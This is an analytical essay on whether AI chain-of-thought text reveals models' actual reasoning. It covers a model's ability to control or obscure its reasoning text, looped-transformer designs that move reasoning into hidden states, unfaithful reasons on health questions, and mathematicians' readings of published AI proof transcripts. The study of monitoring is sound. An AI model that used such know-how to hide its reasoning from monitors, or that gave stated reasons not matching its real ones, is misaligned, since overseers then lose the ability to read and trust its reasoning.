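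This is strong evidence that a model's success doesn't prove its written steps are valid, but it is less direct evidence about what happens when a model needs its text. A record of the wrong maze can't contain the intermediate results for the right one, so these models must have found the route some other way, perhaps by using the extra tokens as filler. So the mazes were not hard enough to force the working into the text, at least for models trained on them.

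The result may also not carry over to large reasoning models. A model trained only on mazes has had no exposure to ordinary language, so its maze training alone determines how it uses each token. Large models start with habits learned from human writing, and their developers do not normally train them on mismatched reasoning. Still, long training on answers alone could weaken those habits.

The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than earlier OpenAI models. People can generally follow the raw text, but it contains more phrases whose meaning is unclear. The institute thought some of these phrases would make sense to a reader with the right background. It also had preliminary evidence that the text becomes harder to read later in long tasks.

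A model that can choose what its reasoning looks like poses another problem. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models at the time had little control over their reasoning text. Astra has much more control, following instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time in transcripts of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

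Two of OpenAI's examples fit the idea that a calculation is harder to keep out of the text than a remembered fact. In one, Astra was asked which official people knew as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. The question needed only recall, so the text could be about anything. In the other, Astra was asked about fast particles reaching a detector and told to alternate capital and small letters. It did so, but its text still contained the working, including the factor 2.7095 by which one quantity had to increase. The comparison is only suggestive because the instructions were also different.

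OpenAI also found that when a task needed written reasoning, Astra could not conceal that reasoning in unrelated text. Earlier OpenAI research found that training a model against the content of its reasoning can make the text less informative.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways that reading a transcript can fail. The text may lack the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form that readers can't understand, or it may be clear and the reader may still draw the wrong conclusion. The first failure is the most serious, because even a better reader can't recover information that isn't in the text. The paper describes a training method that made transcripts reveal more about models' behaviour, including for models whose transcripts had become less revealing. Whether the improvement would survive further training is still unknown.

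### Hints that require working

The best direct support for the argument comes from experiments that vary how much work a hint requires. In August 2025, METR tested hints that models could use only by working something out. When a hint was too complicated for a model to use without writing out its reasoning, the transcript nearly always showed the model working through it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* reports results that agree with this.

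These experiments test the argument better than experiments with simple hints do, because they vary the difficulty of using the hint while keeping the incentive to use it the same. Researchers can also remove the written reasoning and confirm that the model can no longer use the hint, instead of assuming it can't because the hint looks too hard.

The results apply to a particular model at a particular level of difficulty. A hint that takes a person five minutes to decode might have forced GPT-5.6 Sol to write out its reasoning, but Astra may be able to use the hint without doing so. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that fewer tasks would require written reasoning as models became able to do more in their activations. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise claims only that sufficiently difficult tasks require written reasoning, and warns that changes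 in training or design could end this requirement.

OpenAI's ordinary tests of Astra, in which nobody asked it to hide anything, fit this expectation. Its transcripts were shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, and a second model reading them found less of the evidence it needed. OpenAI attributes this mostly to Astra having less need and less tendency to put its reasoning into words. Much of the difference disappeared when the company compared transcripts of similar length.

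Two sets of tests were exceptions. In one, which used health questions, a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but the transcripts gave reasons that looked independent of it. Longer reasoning did not fix this. A model can easily adopt an opinion without any calculation, so the layer limit gives no reason to expect the opinion to appear in the text.

There is good reason to think the text of a long calculation contains results the model used. There is much less reason to think it records why the model chose one approach over another, because that choice may take only a few steps inside the model, even if carrying out the approach takes thousands of tokens.

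### Repeating the layers

All of this assumes that a model passes through its layers once for each token. A design called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, removes that restriction. The model sends its hidden states through some of the same layers several times before it chooses the next token. If a model has *N* layers and repeats *m* of them so that they run *r* times in total, its depth becomes

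*N* + (*r* − 1)*m*

For example, a model with 50 layers that runs 25 of them three times has a depth of 50 + 2 × 25 = 100. If each pass through a layer can still do one squaring, the model can now complete all 100 squarings and write 921 without first writing an intermediate result such as 481.

Adding 50 ordinary layers would have the same effect on depth, but it would also add 50 layers' worth of weights to store and train. Repeating layers increases the depth without adding weights, though the model has to learn to use the extra passes. With few repetitions, the layer limit is higher but still holds. If the layers repeat hundreds of times, a model might do a long piece of reasoning between two words, and the argument from necessity would then apply only to extremely long computations.

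In September 2026, news organisations reported that OpenAI had used this design in GPT-6 Astra. TechCrunch's report, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), described Astra's use of the technique as limited. It relied on an earlier story in The Information, which cited a person with knowledge of Astra's development. Greenblatt responded that his main concern was that developers might later expand the technique until models did almost all their reasoning in hidden states.

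OpenAI has confirmed less than this. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but does not mention recurrent depth. *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces a statement that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, made in response to the reports. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not name the technique or deny using it. Since OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design, outsiders can't convert his statement into a number of layers. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, looped transformers* treats the reports about Astra's architecture as rumours.

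If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra can do at most about twice as many dependent steps per token as GPT-4, and it still has to write down many intermediate results during a long calculation. For a calculation with 10,000 dependent steps, a model that can do 50 steps per token has to write at least 199 intermediate results, and one that can do 100 has to write at least 99.

People disagree about whether greater depth explains why Astra can do more without writing. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 argument, who now works at OpenAI, attributes the decline in monitorability to greater intelligence rather than changes in architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater intelligence can't be the whole explanation, because the improvement was too large. It estimates that Astra's general ability alone would give it a horizon of five to nine minutes without written reasoning,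 rather than 30.

The available figures can't settle this. A horizon measured in human minutes does not rise in proportion to depth, and contamination may account for part of the jump. A more able model could also reach a longer horizon at the same depth by learning shortcuts or fitting more useful work into each layer. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to compare models that differ only in how many times they repeat their layers.

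## What published transcripts of research mathematics show

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of how their models found new mathematical results, and mathematicians read them for signs of where the ideas came from. Outsiders cannot probe or interrupt these models, so they depend on the text the companies release. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is a good first case because the published text is long and several of the mathematicians who checked the proof have commented on it.

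### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2*n*. A finer grid does better. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives the example of a grid with spacing 1/5. A point well inside it has 12 neighbours at distance 1 instead of 4, because 5² equals 3² + 4² as well as 0² + 5². With a good spacing for each *n*, the number of pairs grows like

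*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

for some constant *c*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero, so this is only slightly faster than *n* itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal general-purpose model had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many *n*, some arrangement has at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

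A reader needs to know some of the proof to find its key idea in the transcript. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Some primes, such as 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), factor further in the Gaussian integers. Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which is at distance 1 from zero, so it gives a direction in which grid points can have neighbours at distance 1. With *t* such primes, there are 2ᵗ ways to choose which factor of each goes in the numerator, and each choice gives a direction. But each new prime also enlarges the common denominator, so the grid has to be finer and have more points.

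The new construction keeps the same *t* primes but changes the number system. A number field adds numbers such as *i* or √2 to the ordinary fractions, and its degree measures the size of the extension. The proof uses fields of degree 2*f*, in which each prime breaks into *f* pairs of factors. There are then *tf* choices to make, while the denominator stays fixed as *f* grows.

These factors are ideals, which multiply like numbers but may not correspond to any actual number in the field. Ideals fall into a finite number *h* of classes, and the construction gets its directions from choices that land in the same class. Since there are 2^(*tf*) choices, some class must contain at least 2^(*tf*)/*h* of them. If *h* is at most *H*^*f* for a fixed *H*, then

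number of directions ≥ 2^(*tf*) / *H*^*f* = e^(γ*f*), where γ = *t* log 2 − log *H*

The number of points is at most e^(*Bf*) for a fixed *B*. After allowing for neighbours that fall outside the pattern, the number of pairs is at least ½ *n*^(1 + γ/2*B*), which grows faster than Erdős's rate whenever γ is positive. The proof also needs infinitely many such fields with the same *H* and the same primes. Number theorists have known since the 1960s how to build infinite sequences of this kind, called class field towers.

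### A rewritten summary

OpenAI calls the chain of thought it published an "abridged version" in its announcement and a "rewritten summary" in the document itself, the 125-page *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*. Smithsonian Magazine pointed out that OpenAI did not release the model's original output. People also edited the proof. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a companion paper by nine mathematicians, Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain that the model generated the mathematics in one go and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition.

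Readers therefore can't tell which sentences the model wrote, how long a passage originally was, or whether the rewriting changed the order. The rewriting may also have added hindsight. On page 46, a count of usable directions comes with the comment that "this is still the naive principal count rather than the final argument", and the final argument follows three pages later. The model could have written the comment itself, because page 43 already hints at the fix, but so could an editor who knew how the proof ends.

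The summary is better evidence of what the model did than of what it didn't do. It includes dozens of failed approaches, which an editor would have had little reason to invent.

### Where the key idea first appears

The main steps appear in this order:

| Pages | What the summary contains |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | First attempts with number fields beyond the Gaussian integers, all too weak |
| 6 | A remark that number fields deserve a closer look |
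| 8–9 | A fixed prime splitting in fields of growing degree, then a tower of such fields, both set aside |
| 13–18, 34–35 | A different source of directions, which never works |
| 39 | The fixed prime again, in a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically" |
| 43, 49 | The use of one large class of ideals, which closes a gap in the argument |
| 52 | Doubt about the bound on the number of classes |
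| 87 | A proof of that bound by counting ideals |
| 119 | A switch from one kind of tower to another |

An optimal arrangement of points might need a number field of enormous degree, which the remark on page 6 describes as "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Alon and colleagues quote this remark and compare it to Noga Alon's own view that problems of this kind have deep connections to number theory. The remark only proposes a place to look, and the summary already includes attempts with number fields on pages 2 and 3.

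Arul Shankar, another of the nine, places the crucial idea at "Suppose optimistically" on page 39. He writes that the model then homed in on the proof quite methodically. But most of the idea is already on page 8, where a fixed prime splits completely in a field of high degree and gives exponentially many directions. Page 9 adds a tower of such fields. The summary then drops the approach because the numbers involved might be large enough in the field's other representations to cancel the gain.

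On page 39, the model resolves this objection by observing that in a type of field called a CM field, a number divided by its complex conjugate has length 1 in every representation, so the sizes cancel. This observation seems to have turned an abandoned idea into a proof. The construction first appears 6% of the way through the document, but the model starts pursuing it successfully only at 31%, so the date of the discovery depends on which point is used. These percentages can't be read as shares of the original reasoning, because the summary may have compressed some parts much more than others.

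The summary also shows why a confident statement is a poor sign of success. To keep γ positive, the number of classes must not grow too fast. On page 46, an estimate appears to guarantee this, and the word "Good" follows it. On page 52, the inequality behind the estimate turns out not to be obvious, and the standard substitute is too weak for the proof to work. By page 87, a different, more elementary argument has replaced this approach.

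### The choice of tower

OpenAI's published proof, *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, uses a 3-tower, in which the degree grows by powers of 3. Alon and colleagues say it is unclear why it doesn't use a 2-tower, in which the degree grows by powers of 2, since 2-towers are slightly simpler to write down. They mention one line in the chain of thought about possible "nuisances" with 2-towers that disappear with 3-towers.

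The fuller reason in the summary is that the proof needs totally real fields, meaning that every way of representing them inside the complex numbers uses only real numbers. A step that doubles the degree can break this condition, for example by adding the square root of a negative number, but the steps in a 3-tower can't. Someone working with 2-towers therefore has to distinguish ordinary ideal classes from narrow ones.

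OpenAI's document discusses this distinction for much of pages 86 and 87 and settles on the ordinary version. On page 118, however, it again describes one of the fields as "narrow". On the next page it switches to 3-towers and lists the narrow classes among the complications. The closing sentence on page 125 says that the advantage of the new route is that it removes them.

The model did not need to switch towers to get a proof, because pages 86 to 93 already contain a full argument with 2-towers. Convenience is the most likely explanation, and the slip on page 118 suggests that the bookkeeping was causing trouble. However, the evidence for this is a reason stated in a rewritten text. OpenAI could test the explanation by rerunning the model from just before the switch, with and without the confusion about narrow classes in the text, and counting how often it changes towers.

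### What the mathematicians concluded

Shankar observes that the model spends most of the chain of thought trying to build a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. He takes this as a sign of some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition towards constructions. The summary supports the claim about long shots, since it shows the model returning to number fields after several failures. It is weaker evidence of a predisposition towards constructions, because an editor summarising a successful disproof might well have kept more of the attempts at constructions than of the attempts to prove the conjecture. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how much of the original went to each.

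Sawin explains why people might have missed the construction. Using more and more primes in a fixed number field, as Erdős did, gives the same rate whichever field is chosen, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. The same obstacle appears on page 8 of the summary, where a first calculation ends with the comment that degree has not helped yet. The next attempt, in the following paragraph, uses a prime that splits completely. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of increasing the degree but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

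W. T. Gowers asks how hard the proof was to find. He suggests measuring this by the hints that an expert would need. If *k* bits of hints allow an expert to finish the proof in time *t*, the difficulty is something like 2ᵏ + *t*, because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. For the unit distance problem, he proposes three:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Generalise the best known construction.
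3. Use number fields of increasing degree, with primes of bounded size.

The third came from Sawin, who thought it would help a great deal but probably not reduce the rest to an exercise. Gowers's impression is that the total is fairly short. He was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture, because he thinks a proof would have required a major new idea.

The summary provides a rough check on this list. All three hints appear in some form by page 9, but the working version takes another thirty pages. This fits Sawin's view that more was needed. It also suggests that part of the difficulty, which a list of hints doesn't capture, was judging which of many ideas deserved more effort.

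Gowers draws only one inference from the chain of thought, a cautious one. He sees no obvious sign that the model searches through possible hints less efficiently than people do, but says that a lot of additional "actual thought" may lie behind each written step. In later measurements, GPT-6 Astra could solve many competition problems without writing any working, which gives this possibility some support. A summary makes efficiency even harder to judge, because it hides how much the model wrote about each idea.

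Victor Wang raises the question of credit, because he thinks the chain of thought likely indicates that the model used papers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna on towers with prescribed primes. On pages 47 and 49, the summary links such theorems to Hajir and Maire. This is good evidence that the model associated the theorems with them, but weaker evidence that the idea came from their papers, because the summary had already described the kind of tower the proof needed. The model also then built its own argument from older results.

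Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the AI-written paper does not properly cite closely related work. When human authors omit such a citation, colleagues assume that they did not know the work. Wood notes that this assumption fails for a model that is in some sense familiar with the whole literature. A missing citation is therefore almost no evidence that the model found an idea independently.

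### One successful run among many

The published summary describes one successful run. OpenAI later tested how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computation, and according to Understanding AI, they succeeded only about half the time even with the largest token budget. The failed runs would help show which step was decisive. The hard step was the one on page 39 if the models usually proposed a fixed prime in a growing field in those runs but gave up on it, and the one on page 8 if they usually never proposed it.

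Experiments with hints could be another way to study the same question. Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma found that GPT-5.5, a publicly available model, could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. Trying several hints and comparing the success rates would show which idea a model is missing. Unlike reading a summary, this method does not depend on whether the written steps are the ones that produced the proof.

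Wood's broader point is that the published result does not show how often a model has claimed a proof and been wrong. Even a faithful transcript of a success can't show this. She also thinks mathematicians are not prepared for false proofs that look convincing.

OpenAI's next large release partly addressed this. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of new results from an internal model. The company published how many problems it had attempted, estimates of the computation used and computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. OpenAI said it added these details for "scientific transparency and openness". It had consulted an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study.

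The release also included ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Like the unit distance document, these are abridged transcripts, so calling them reasoning traces would be misleading. A mathematician can learn from them which approaches OpenAI considers important. OpenAI does not say in the announcement how it chose the ten, so they may not be typical of the rest.

### A discovery spread over sixty agents

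In August 2026, Anthropic published a result on the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. The result did not come from a single chain of thought. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are the points where it equals zero, and states that all the zeros that determine the distribution of prime numbers lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

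Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the full hypothesis. In the first attempt, Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again. Over a day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task). They ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts, checked results numerically against known zeros and refereed one another's work. The two sessions produced 31 million output tokens.

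Each subagent normally has its own transcript, and the coordinator sees only what the subagent reports back. A subagent can therefore report an idea without the reasons for it, and the idea may then appear in another transcript as an established fact. Someone who read only the coordinator's transcript might think the idea originated when the report arrived. The coordinator may also have suggested the approach, which a reader could miss by looking only at the successful subagent's transcript. To trace the idea, a reader would have to check all the messages between the coordinator and the subagents.

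The transcripts are also too long for most people to read in full. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, 31 million tokens come to 23 million words, which would take about 1,500 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Most readers will rely on a search program, another model or someone's summary.

Anthropic released Claude's explanation of how it arrived at the result, along with what it calls detailed transcripts of the process. The explanation is a reconstructed transcript. It may be accurate, but it needs to be checked against the original record, because Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a mistaken account of how it did addition. Anthropic does not specify in the announcement whether the transcripts include Claude's raw reasoning or only its messages, commands and results.

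A record of commands can still answer some questions about timing. If a subagent wrote a script to test an inequality, the inequality existed by then, whether or not the surrounding text is faithful. Claude's subagents also downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already published the finding. According to Anthropic, they did this after Claude had found the result, so the idea can't have come from those downloads. This timing doesn't rule out that Claude already knew some of the papers from its training. Anthropic describes the result as combining earlier work by several mathematicians with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000.

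Anthropic also reports that Claude was sceptical at first and that messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself" seem to have helped. The second attempt followed this encouragement, but it also went much deeper and used about 60 subagents, so one failure followed by one success doesn't show whether the encouragement helped. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with the same resources and neutral messages.

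### Reading raw transcripts

In 2025, OpenAI gave the research group Epoch AI 29 raw transcripts from o3-mini-high, a small reasoning model of the time. The model was working on problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose answers a program can check, and it answered 13 of the 29 correctly. Epoch asked 14 mathematicians to analyse and rate the transcripts.

The mathematicians agreed that the model was extremely knowledgeable. About two-thirds of the transcripts scored at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results. The mathematicians also found the reasoning informal, and one called the model a "vibes-based inductive reasoner". About 75% of the transcripts contained hallucinations, such as misremembered formulas. The mathematicians disagreed about how closely the reasoning resembled a human mathematician's.

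Some of these findings depended on having the raw text. In one transcript, the model guessed a general rule from its experiments and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove the rule. Epoch found such shortcuts in a substantial minority of the correct solutions. A summary might have presented the rule as an ordinary step, and the final answer would have looked the same with or without a proof. An editor would probably have cut a passage in another transcript where the model got stuck in a loop, repeatedly announcing its final answer and occasionally recalculating.

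Several of the mathematicians thought the model lacked creativity because it ran through a few favourite ideas and then stopped making progress. This reasonably describes the raw text and many of the results, but it is weaker as a claim about what the model considered, since the model may have rejected other ideas without writing them down. Epoch acknowledges that the written reasoning may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answers, and did not prioritise examining this.

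The sample is also limited, because OpenAI ran the tests with its own software on a subset of the problems, and Epoch did not receive all the transcripts. The model tested is now far behind the leading ones, so the finding that it lacked creativity is weak evidence about current systems. Shankar, by contrast, credited the unit distance model with original and ingenious ideas. He had a much stronger result to judge from than Epoch's mathematicians did, but a less complete record of the reasoning.

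### What a proof checker can settle

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Claude, working with another Anthropic employee, produced a Lean version of its result on the zeta zeros. If a proof passes this check, and people have confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, then the theorem is true. Readers don't have to trust the model's account of its reasoning or its claim of success. The check establishes that a valid justification exists, which is the strictest sense of "the model has worked out the answer".

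A Lean check also gives a latest possible date for the discovery, since the proof must have existed when it was checked, but it doesn't show what happened before then. Lean would accept the same file whether the model found the main idea in its first minute, found it after 650 failures, or copied it from a paper.

A correct proof may not resemble the reasoning that led to it. The model's unit distance proof uses a 3-tower and many primes. Alon and colleagues published a version, also valid, that uses a 2-tower and a single prime, following a simplification by Sawin. For one explicit choice of primes, this version gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture. A reader who had only the shorter proof could not tell that the model had needed to control many primes at once, or that it had worked through the 2-tower version before abandoning it.
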